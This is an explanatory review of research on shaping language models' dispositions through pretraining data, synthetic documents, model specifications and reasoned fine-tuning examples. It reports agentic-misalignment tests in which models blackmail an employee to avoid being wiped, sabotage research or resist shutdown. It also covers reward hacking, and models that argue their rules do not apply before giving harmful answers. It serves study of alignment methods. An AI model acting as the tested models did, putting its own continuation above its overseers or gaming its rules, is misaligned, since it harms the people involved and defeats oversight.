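Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied a similar idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters that later became assistants. They rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote the moderately harmful text to add context and explanation. For example, a page of lynching postcards became a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child. The worst text became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The researchers then turned these dialogues into educational articles about why such requests are wrong.

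Every model received the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and was then fine-tuned on school mathematics. The table gives the share of harmful requests the models complied with after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0, the safest | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of moderately harmful text | 33.6% |
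| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

The full method also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages, much like the "bad" label in conditional training. When the model writes, a search procedure can drop the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. This brought the rate down to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the tag only in instruction tuning.

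Before the mathematics training, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. The effect of their different pretraining became visible only after this fine-tuning, which had nothing to do with safety. A developer who tests a model straight after post-training could therefore miss the effect.

Training on only the safest text made the final model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Korbak and colleagues got good results from discarding text, but they tested something different. A model that has rarely seen insults will rarely write one unprompted, whereas refusing a harmful request requires the model to recognise the harm.

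The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, although its own figures show a larger drop for refusal dialogues (8.5 points) than for moral education (5.1 points). The researchers added the ingredients in a fixed order, so each one's separate effect is uncertain. The refusal dialogues also closely resemble ordinary post-training data, so some of the benefit may come from training on far more refusals, regardless of the training stage.

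### Pretraining on stories about AI

Web text contains a lot of discussion of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this text and then told to act as an AI assistant might behave like those systems, a possibility that Tice and colleagues call self-fulfilling misalignment. To test it, they trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text.

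- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary text.
- For the filtered model, a list of words and phrases removed about 9% of pretraining documents, including nearly all negative portrayals of AI. Other documents from the same collection took their place.
- The misalignment model trained on the ordinary text and on synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly. These made up about 1% of the total.
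- The alignment model received about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when much is at stake.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The bad option always offered some advantage, such as more power or protection from being shut down. The researchers asked every question in eight forms, with the options in both orders.

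Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the article and podcast questions, with roughly 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each question. They took the form of news reports, research papers, lectures or fiction, and explained why the AI system had rejected the other option.

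All four models then went through the same post-training, first on about 2.15 million conversations and then with DPO. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad action. For the last column, the prompt also told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Model | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions |
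|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misalignment text added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Alignment text added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered base model had only a weak preference for the good actions. Filtering strengthened that preference, but adding good examples strengthened it far more. The improvement carried over to the textbook questions, for which the researchers had written no documents. The extra misalignment text had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook ones.

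Post-training narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the alignment model from 36 points to about 25. The remaining gap is good evidence that a tendency from pretraining can outlast ordinary post-training. However, the safety examples in this post-training dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, and very few covered deception or seeking power. Examples covering the same situations as the test might have narrowed the gap further.

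Results from other models suggest that this is possible. Olmo 2, an openly released model of similar size, chose the bad action on 8% of the article questions under the same prompt, matching the alignment model without training on these synthetic documents. Its successor, Olmo 3, did so on 13%. Both are much more capable than the four experimental models and were trained on different data, so the comparison isn't controlled.

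### Adding the text late

Pretraining a model again for every new set of documents would be slow and expensive, so Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only during midtraining, or only in a short run of continued pretraining afterwards. The short run used one billion tokens, half synthetic and half replay. The table shows the percentage of bad choices on the article questions. Without synthetic documents, the rates were 45% for the base model and 34% after post-training.

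| When the model saw the documents | Synthetic tokens | Alignment text: base | Alignment text: post-trained | Misalignment text: base | Misalignment text: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9 | 9 | 51 | 21 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6 | 14 | 67 | 42 |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 1 | 9 | 74 | 43 |

After post-training, half a billion tokens added at the very end of pretraining worked as well as eleven times as many spread throughout. So a developer can use an existing base model without having influenced its training from the beginning.

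The cost is also low at this scale. The researchers paid about $500 for roughly a billion synthetic tokens, so half a billion would cost about $250. A full training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so further training on one billion tokens would take about 36 processor-hours and cost about $64 at their assumed rate of $1.75 an hour. The developer must then pay for post-training and testing.

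General ability fell slightly, from an average of 49% over seven benchmarks for the unfiltered model to 47% with late insertion and 45% with documents throughout. Some individual scores fell further. Both late versions lost six points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the version with documents throughout lost eleven on two tests of basic science and common sense. Some of this may be chance, since the researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition.

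The misalignment model's results are harder to explain. It made more bad choices than the unfiltered model before post-training (51% against 45%), but fewer afterwards (21% against 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early might make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, which resembles the explanation for why training on only safe text backfired in *Safety Pretraining*. But the models that saw misalignment text late ended up worse than the unfiltered model, at 42 and 43%, so seeing bad behaviour doesn't seem to be enough to help on its own.

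The cause may be early exposure, the larger quantity of text, or chance variation in a single run. The misalignment model's rate of bad choices dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of misalignment text in its training data hadn't changed, and the researchers couldn't find the reason. Their error bars cover only differences in question wording, not how much the results might vary in a second training run. Adding stories of bad behaviour in the hope of a better final model would be reckless on this evidence.

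### How far the good behaviour extends

The textbook questions only partly test whether the good behaviour holds in unfamiliar situations, because the same model wrote them, they use the same two-option format, and they cover many of the same risks.

Tice and colleagues also tried a broader approach, adding fiction about kind and reliable AI characters to midtraining. This included about 880 million tokens of classic stories rewritten to add such a character, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. Success would have been stronger evidence of a general disposition, but the fiction improved the models' choices much less than the documents about specific high-stakes situations did. Much of the fiction is plot and scenery, so the useful content may have been too sparse. The models may also have been too small to apply an example of everyday kindness to a decision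 about escaping human control.

The models also differed little on questionnaires that measure five broad personality traits, such as agreeableness. The alignment base model showed less manipulativeness and callousness than the unfiltered one, but post-training removed most of these differences.

The test is also multiple choice, which is very different from doing a job over many steps with real tools. The researchers say their models were too small for more realistic tests. The retailer's assistant could reliably choose "tell the customer the truth" from two options and still mislead a customer in the tenth message of a difficult conversation.

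When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, the rates of bad choices stayed roughly the same. But the alignment text did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers trained all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and every model became broadly misaligned. After training on financial advice, for example, even the alignment model recommended "absolute censorship" to someone who asked what to do as ruler of the world. None of the four pretraining mixtures was consistently better than the others.

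A good tendency from pretraining may thus survive fine-tuning on unrelated material but not fine-tuning on examples of harmful behaviour. If the retailer fine-tunes on old sales chats, it should first remove those in which staff misled customers, even if the base model's supplier prepared its pretraining data very carefully.

### Why removal works better for knowledge

Removing text from the pretraining data can keep a model ignorant of a subject much more reliably than it can give the model a good disposition. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, leaving out most of the biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. Their simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining text. Another version sent some flagged documents to a classifier,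 which returned the harmless ones to the training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that made them judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Filtering did not appear to damage their general knowledge. They also stayed largely ignorant when the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after pretraining failed much sooner, and some failed even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text.

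A model can use a fact in its prompt even if its weights don't store that fact. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well, because they lacked the facts but could still read and reason. A post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject blocked such answers, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with a summary in the prompt.

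This means the developer of a system with retrieval has to control the index as well as the training data. It can also be useful, because a company could keep sensitive material out of the weights and let only trusted users search it.

O'Brien and colleagues also examined models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering harmful text did not consistently make them harder to corrupt through fine-tuning. They suspect that knowledge and dispositions respond differently to filtering because a precise fact comes from a small set of documents, and a model can't learn it without them. A tendency such as rudeness or obedience to harmful requests needs no precise information, so a model can pick it up from all sorts of text.

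Filtering the training data also affects knowledge and behaviour differently. The assistant can't reveal a supplier's name that the retailer has kept out of the data. But even if the retailer removes every example of dishonest selling, the assistant still has to say something when a customer asks whether a discount ends tonight. It will draw on whatever else it has learnt about selling, pleasing people and answering questions, and good examples give it something better to draw on.

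Tice and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for dispositions. Their unfiltered model started from the unfiltered pretraining run in *Deep Ignorance*. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, adding good examples lowered it to 9%, and doing both lowered it to 4%. After post-training, the two models with good examples differed by only two points, at 9% without filtering and 7% with it.

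However, the filter was crude and removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with the unfavourable, so a more careful filter might do better. The synthetic documents were written for the situations in the test, and less closely matched examples would probably do worse.

Adding text is not always the better choice for knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues tried to deepen models' ignorance of biology by adding false biology to the last stage of training, but this often raised the models' scores on real biology. They suspect that the documents, which a language model had rewritten one at a time, didn't form a coherent false account. That fits with Slocum and colleagues' finding that consistency made implanted beliefs much stronger.

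### Are dispositions settled before fine-tuning?

The case for using pretraining data to shape dispositions rests partly on the premise that a model's values are mostly in place before fine-tuning starts. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue theoretically for something close to this. They treat a language model as a program that compresses text, and a model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. When trained on new data, it loses more of its fit to small datasets than to large ones.

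They compare this to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one, and here the size $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathcal{P}_{p_\theta} \,\|\, \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\right)$$

$F$ is the disturbance from further fine-tuning, and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions move away from dataset $i$. Tice and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning. On this theory, a small disturbance would damage the model's fit to the fine-tuning data very roughly 140 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The model would then drift back towards its earlier behaviour, which Ji and colleagues call elasticity.

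They also report experiments in which aligned models deteriorated quickly under further training, then more slowly as they neared their pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The loss of refusals after mathematics training in *Safety Pretraining* fits this pattern.

However, the theory leaves out the order of training. Its main theorem describes a model that learns from all the datasets together, so only their sizes matter. In practice, the data seen last can have much more influence. Half a billion tokens of alignment text at the end changed the base model's choices more than 5.5 billion spread throughout training. The theorem also concerns how well a model predicts two bodies of text, but a model could forget the exact phrasing of its fine-tuning examples and keep the tendency they taught.

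Tice and colleagues tested for elasticity when they trained their models further on Python and multiple-choice questions, and found none. The models stayed near their post-training rates instead of returning to their pretraining ones. This is evidence against elasticity being a general law, but the test was mild. Post-training had moved the unfiltered model by only 11 points, which left little to undo, and the models had already been trained on the same multiple-choice questions.

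Post-training can also change values in ways that depend on the method. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) tracked the values that models express during post-training and separated the effects of the data and the training algorithm. Using synthetic preference data with controlled values, they found that different preference optimisation algorithms led to different values even when the data was the same. If pretraining had already fixed a model's values, the choice of algorithm should have made little difference. Under pressure, a model may not act on the values it expresses, so this is weaker evidence about dispositions such as honesty when a sale is at stake.

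Emergent misalignment is stronger evidence against the premise, since a narrow set of harmful examples overrode everything the alignment model had learnt from its documents. The premise should be only that pretraining gives a model default tendencies, which can last through later training that doesn't address them. Pretraining data still matters, because no developer can write post-training examples for every situation.

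The default doesn't have to form early in pretraining either. If the furniture retailer can get the weights of a base model, it could add a late stage of training on documents about shop assistants that tell customers the truth, mixed with replay. Some developers use midtraining in a similar way to teach a model its specification, with mixed success. The documents should describe particular situations, such as a customer who wants to put an aquarium on a weak shelf. They should explain why a lie would be tempting and why the assistant rejects it, because many of the successful alignment documents had this form. The retailer would then have to do its own post-training and test the model in long conversations about situations the documents left out.

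## Why do examples of good behaviour not always generalise?

Even with a well-prepared base model, the retailer still has to teach its assistant to sell honestly, and fine-tuning it on many honest replies may not be enough. When Anthropic trained a Claude model on thousands of examples of correct conduct, the model's behaviour changed surprisingly little, even in situations much like the examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to the examples showing right actions with little of the reasoning behind them. Training on replies that explained their reasons worked far better. Experiments by other groups support part of this account, but they also suggest that reasons are neither always necessary nor always enough.

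### A test in which misbehaviour pays

In 2025 Anthropic published a case study of what it calls agentic misalignment. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by reading and sending email. The test gives the agent a strong goal, such as serving American interests, and access to a fictional company's email. The agent learns from the messages that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can accept the wipe, object openly or threaten to reveal the affair. In other scenarios, the agent can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. The score is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves.

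Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of test runs. In the shorter version of their article, Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test, and later models may have read about it during pretraining. The experiments below mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 or their base models, which Anthropic pretrained before publishing the case study.

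### What a model does where training has gaps

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have rewarded it by mistake, training on other tasks might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI system. They favour the last explanation, since Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. On this account, the model treats an inbox full of secrets as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as a science fiction writer might.

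To test this, they changed the name of the AI system in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though its rate as Claude was still quite high. The effect of safety training thus seems to have depended partly on the prompt casting the model as Claude. The result fits the fallback explanation, but it doesn't show that the bad behaviour came from pretraining. An unfamiliar name might also make the scenario look more like fiction.

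The researchers also ran a smaller version of their post-training, limited mostly to alignment data, on a smaller model. Misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off early, so more of the same data would probably not have fixed the problem.

Their case against a side effect from other training is weaker. They point out that misalignment kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model without special preparation. But that reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it can't show what happens when a developer rewards a model for finishing coding tasks or other work.

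### Ten thousand correct actions

The team first trained on scenarios with the same structure as the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an assistant a strong goal that it could reach by unethical means. The researchers sampled Claude's responses and kept about 10,000 in which the assistant did not use those means. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses only reduced its average misalignment on three honeypots from 22% to 15%.

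They then added an instruction to the prompt when sampling responses and removed it before training. The best instruction was for the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. Training on these responses reduced misalignment to about 3%.

Both sets of responses contained only good actions. In one of the plain responses, an assistant for repairing fishing boats had the chance to sabotage a rival system. It wrote mostly about the rival's safety record and the coming contest between the two systems, then briefly ruled out sabotage. In one of the reasoned responses, an assistant had the chance to falsify performance data to avoid an unfair comparison. It explained why this would be deceptive, called the comparison unfair and planned to object through proper channels.

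One likely reason for the weak result is that Claude had written the plain responses itself. If a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of cases, discarding those cases raises the probability of every remaining response from $p(y \mid x)$ to

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1-m}$$

If $m$ was also 22% in the training scenarios, each good response became only 1.28 times as likely. The model would therefore have written most of the training text anyway, and had little to learn from it. This calculation is an illustration and not part of the study.

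Examples of actions also leave the reason for the action open. Suppose a model could explain its training data $D$ by a broad rule $B$, "don't harm people to reach a goal", or by a narrow one $N$, "don't sabotage rival systems". An ideal learner would compare them by

$$\frac{p(B \mid D)}{p(N \mid D)} = \frac{p(B)}{p(N)} \prod_i \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, B)}{p(y_i \mid x_i, N)}$$

where $x_i$ is a situation and $y_i$ the response to it. If both rules lead to the same response, every factor in the product is 1, and 10,000 examples leave the odds where pretraining put them. A response that gives its reasons is more likely under one rule than the other. If it is twice as likely under the broad rule, ten such responses multiply the odds by about 1,000. Fine-tuning doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it faces the same ambiguity.

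### Advice for people in difficult situations

Training on near-copies of a test makes the test less useful, because a good score may then reflect only a narrow fix for cases like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid wants automatic defences to act without human approval on a larger part of the network, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. An earlier automatic response had cut power to 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse, and explains why operators and regulators should take part in the decision.

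The dataset took six steps to produce:

1. Split Anthropic's constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a hard problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt.
5. Sample a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it better.

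The table compares the datasets by average misalignment on the three honeypots. The figure for the full advice dataset follows from the paper's statement that the final rewrite reduced misalignment 19-fold.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
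| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without step 4 | – | 2% |
| Advice, without step 6 | – | 19% |

Three million tokens of advice thus matched a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the test. The advice-trained model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which tests for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on near-copies of the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

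Without the final rewrite, the advice dataset still had varied dilemmas and sensible answers, but the result, 19%, was hardly better than with no extra training. Changing the kind of situation was therefore not enough. The rewrite made the difference, but it could add reasons, bring in more of the constitution and improve the writing, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasons were the cause.

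### Stories and a constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the expectations that the model might be falling back on. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that act in line with the constitution, then on ordinary chat. A base model wrote the stories, none of which were about blackmail or the other test scenarios. Misalignment was still significantly lower than in a model trained without the stories.

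Another set, of about 12,000 stories, portrayed what the researchers call good mental health. The characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in hard conversations, while the narration described their thinking. Adding these 30 million tokens to the other documents reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked as well.

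Combining stories with a large set of documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the documents approached 350 million tokens. The most effective documents imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in an essay on a country's laws. The 19% can't be compared with the 3% from fine-tuning, because the two experiments started from different models and used different tests. But training on the documents clearly took far more text than training on the advice.

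To see whether the gains would last, the researchers put four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions that started with better documents or better chat examples kept their lead throughout. This is encouraging, but the rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the two conflict.

Variety in the reinforcement learning tasks also helped. The researchers added varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed to chats with harmful requests. Misalignment on the honeypots fell somewhat faster, even though the users' requests had not changed. A model that has only practised refusing in plain chats may treat the mere presence of tools as a different situation.

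The gap between the models' answers about Claude's beliefs and their answers about their own is consistent with the name test. It remained after fine-tuning on replies that fitted the constitution, and even Claude Opus 4.5 had it. A model can therefore describe Claude's values correctly without fully treating them as its own. However, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so the knowledge may have affected their behaviour. It is hard to say whether it did, because more document training probably improved both scores.

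### Evidence from other groups

These are a developer's results on its own models, with its own data and partly private tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out catastrophic actions in others. Several studies from 2026 allow a partial check of the results.

The closest support comes from *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Johns Hopkins University. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters wrote its own dilemmas from a model specification adapted partly from Claude's constitution. The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. The model answered them with the specification in its prompt and graded its own answers. It then trained on the best answers, including the reasoning, with the specification removed. The training used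 only single-turn chats, yet average misalignment in the agentic scenarios fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. The model also carried out fewer harmful requests in another test that used tools, and remained as capable as before on harmless tasks.

A simpler method that trained on reasoning about the same specification, but with more basic prompts, reached 11.6%. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from reasoning about a specification, and the rest from better dilemmas and grading. The study didn't include a version with the same actions but no reasoning, so it doesn't test the central claim directly.

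De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came closer to such a test. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on replies to everyday questions involving animals. One set of replies gave animal suffering as a reason for the advice, while another gave the same practical advice for ordinary reasons. The first set made the model express more concern for animals on new questions. This supports the claim about reasons, although the test rewarded the kind of language those replies contained. The same approach also strengthened a tendency to resist being shut down, so reasons can spread bad dispositions as well as good ones.

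Their simplest experiment complicates the contrast between dispositions and formats. They trained a model to box its final answers to mathematics questions, then asked it questions on other subjects.

| Training examples | Non-mathematical answers in a box |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With a sentence saying that the model always boxes its answer | 94.5% |
| With a neutral sentence about something else | 62.5% |

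Boxing an answer is purely a matter of format, yet examples alone hardly spread it beyond mathematics. The examples fitted both "box every answer" and "box mathematical answers", the same ambiguity as before. Stating the rule resolved it. But de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why an irrelevant sentence also had such a large effect, which is a reason for caution about any study that credits the content of added text without testing irrelevant text as a control.

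Baines, Bostock and colleagues found a similar limit with rules of conduct in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They had models choose ships for trade routes under an invented charter of seven rules. After fine-tuning on correct choices that involved only five of the rules, the largest model followed those five almost perfectly but followed the other two only 19% of the time. Training it on documents about the whole charter before fine-tuning raised that only to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

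Training on documents alone has had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories that Tice and colleagues had written about AI systems in high-stakes situations. Stories of AI systems behaving well reduced blackmail, but on most of the other realistic chat tests they did no better than stories of AI systems misbehaving, and on average neither kind helped in the agentic tests. The model had no other safety training and wasn't trained on documents about a specification, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it does suggest that a lower blackmail rate is weak evidence of a broad change in behaviour.

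Some evidence suggests that developers don't need to teach a model ethics explicitly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with hard, realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The model beat one trained with the same amount of computing on 44 of 53 separately built tests, and scored an average of 9.1 points higher across all 53. When the conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects. The traits and difficult trade-offs in the conversations may matter more than a wide range of subjects. However, the rewards favoured good judgement in detail, so the training still went beyond bare actions.

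The most direct challenge to the role of reasons comes from *It's Just a Small Weapon*. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three versions of a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, each on a different constitution with the same five rules. One constitution gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The three models behaved much alike. None took fewer harmful actions than the original model on the agentic misalignment test, and two took somewhat more.

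This weakens any general claim that adding a reason to a rule improves conduct, though each constitution had only one training run. The experiment tests Anthropic's method less directly, because all three models had trained on answers that reasoned about their constitution. Loyalty to a country is also an odd reason not to harm people, and a model may learn little from a reason that doesn't explain the rule.

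### When the rewards point the other way

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, but they had nearly caught up after 120 steps. Before 92% of their harmful answers, these models argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. Training a model to reason about rules didn't stop it from breaking them, and apparently made it more likely to look for exceptions.

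Jose and Stastny found that documents can make misalignment worse. After learning to hack, models trained on favourable documents about reward hacking scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learnt to hack without the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say that their own methods don't replace sound rewards, and don't claim that they would stop a model from learning to hack in tasks that encourage it.

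### Examples for an honest shop assistant

Examples of a format or a disposition need to cover more than one kind of situation. A developer can usually supply these for a format. The retailer can list the subjects customers ask about and include a few replies in house style on each, without explaining why the replies have three sentences. Temptations to lie are too varied to list, so examples of honesty have to make the general principle clear, and the most promising way to do that is to include reasons.

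A useful dataset would include examples in which staff ask for advice, such as a manager who wants to hide a fault in a shelf until the end of the quarter. The reply should explain what customers need to know and suggest an honest way to meet the sales target. The retailer could also write matched pairs of examples, where a discount really ends tonight in one but not the other, so that the assistant doesn't learn to distrust every deadline. Some examples should include tools and long instructions. A strong model should then rewrite each reply with the honesty policy in its context, since this step mattered most in Anthropic's experiments.

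The retailer should mix these examples with ordinary replies from its original chat model. De la Fuente and Conmy found that this mixture preserved a larger Qwen model's abilities and its trained conduct, whereas ordinary training afterwards eroded the conduct. If the examples show the assistant advising managers, the retailer can test whether it stays honest as an agent that negotiates with a supplier or handles refunds under pressure to save money. If the retailer later uses reinforcement learning, it shouldn't reward completed sales alone, because the assistant could learn to mislead customers and justify this by arguing that the honesty policy doesn't cover the case.

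## Can reading about intended values before fine-tuning change what fine-tuning teaches?

The retailer could have the model read about its honesty policy before fine-tuning on ordinary replies, instead of explaining the policy in every sample reply. Experiments from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggest that this reading can determine which value a model learns from examples consistent with several values. An independent study with larger models found the same effect when the examples were ambiguous, but most of it usually disappeared when 164 of the 8,192 examples clearly favoured a different value.

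### Examples that fit more than one motive

Good sales advice is often both honest and profitable. If a customer wants a desk for a 120-centimetre alcove, an assistant that cares about the truth and one that cares only about sales will both recommend a desk that fits. Their advice would differ only if the shop had no such desk. Training on thousands of replies about desks that fit can teach a model what to recommend, but it doesn't determine which motive the model learns, because both motives lead to the same replies.

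For the ideal learner described in the previous section, ambiguous examples don't change the odds between the two motives. If every fine-tuning example is ambiguous, the odds before fine-tuning decide the result, and documents about honesty can shift those odds towards the honest motive.

Fine-tuning examples that clearly show a different motive soon outweigh the documents. Suppose the documents make an honesty motive a billion times as likely as a sales motive, and each reply that lies to close a sale is ten times as likely under the sales motive as under the honesty motive. After nine such replies, the two motives are equally likely. The numbers are invented and fine-tuning only loosely resembles ideal learning, but the experiments with ambiguous examples show much the same pattern.

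### Reading the specification before the examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested a method with four steps:

1. The developer writes a model specification that sets out the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.
2. A language model writes varied documents that discuss the specification, such as memos, research reports and blog posts.
3. The model being trained reads these documents with the ordinary next-token loss.
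4. It then trains on sample conversations in which an assistant follows the specification.

In their first experiment, the sample conversations included cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one specification that gave affordability as the reason and another that gave American values. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

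The first model came to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*, a news report on the study, the documents had to present the behaviour, a taste in cheese, as a consequence of the value. It was not enough for the two to appear together in the training data.

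The documents could also change a model's values directly, without affecting what it learns from the cheese. Baines and colleagues separated the two effects when they repeated the experiment on six models. With $T$ for the strength of a value, they calculated

$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{cheese only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither})$$

For example, scores of 70, 45, 50 and 40 would give a result of 15 points that neither kind of training explains by itself. Of the twelve results from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were too close to zero to tell whether there was an effect. For Llama, the family used in the original experiment, the result was +16 points for American values and −4 for affordability, though the −4 could be chance.

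The replication was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable. It also used one training run per condition, while Li and colleagues used four. Its results still suggest that documents often shift a model's values by themselves, but that they less consistently change what the model learns from later examples.

### From single replies to an agent facing replacement

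Li and colleagues also used the more realistic agentic misalignment tests, in which an email agent can do harm to avoid being replaced. Their specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The sample conversations were single exchanges without tools. The table gives average misalignment.

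| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 54% |
| Sample replies with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then sample replies with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row uses only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its specification before it answers. The full method also includes reinforcement learning, so it might do better.

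Training on documents and then on replies without reasoning also works better than training only on replies with reasoning. This could help a developer who reads a model's reasoning for warning signs and would rather not train on it, in case training makes the reasoning less revealing.

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and measured 3% and 11%, close to the original figures. The results are therefore fairly solid, but narrow, because the specification dealt with self-preservation and protecting one's goals, the same temptations used in the test. The models had to carry a lesson from chat to an agent's work, but not to a new moral subject. Both models had also finished chat training before they read the documents, so this was strictly continued pretraining, not midtraining.

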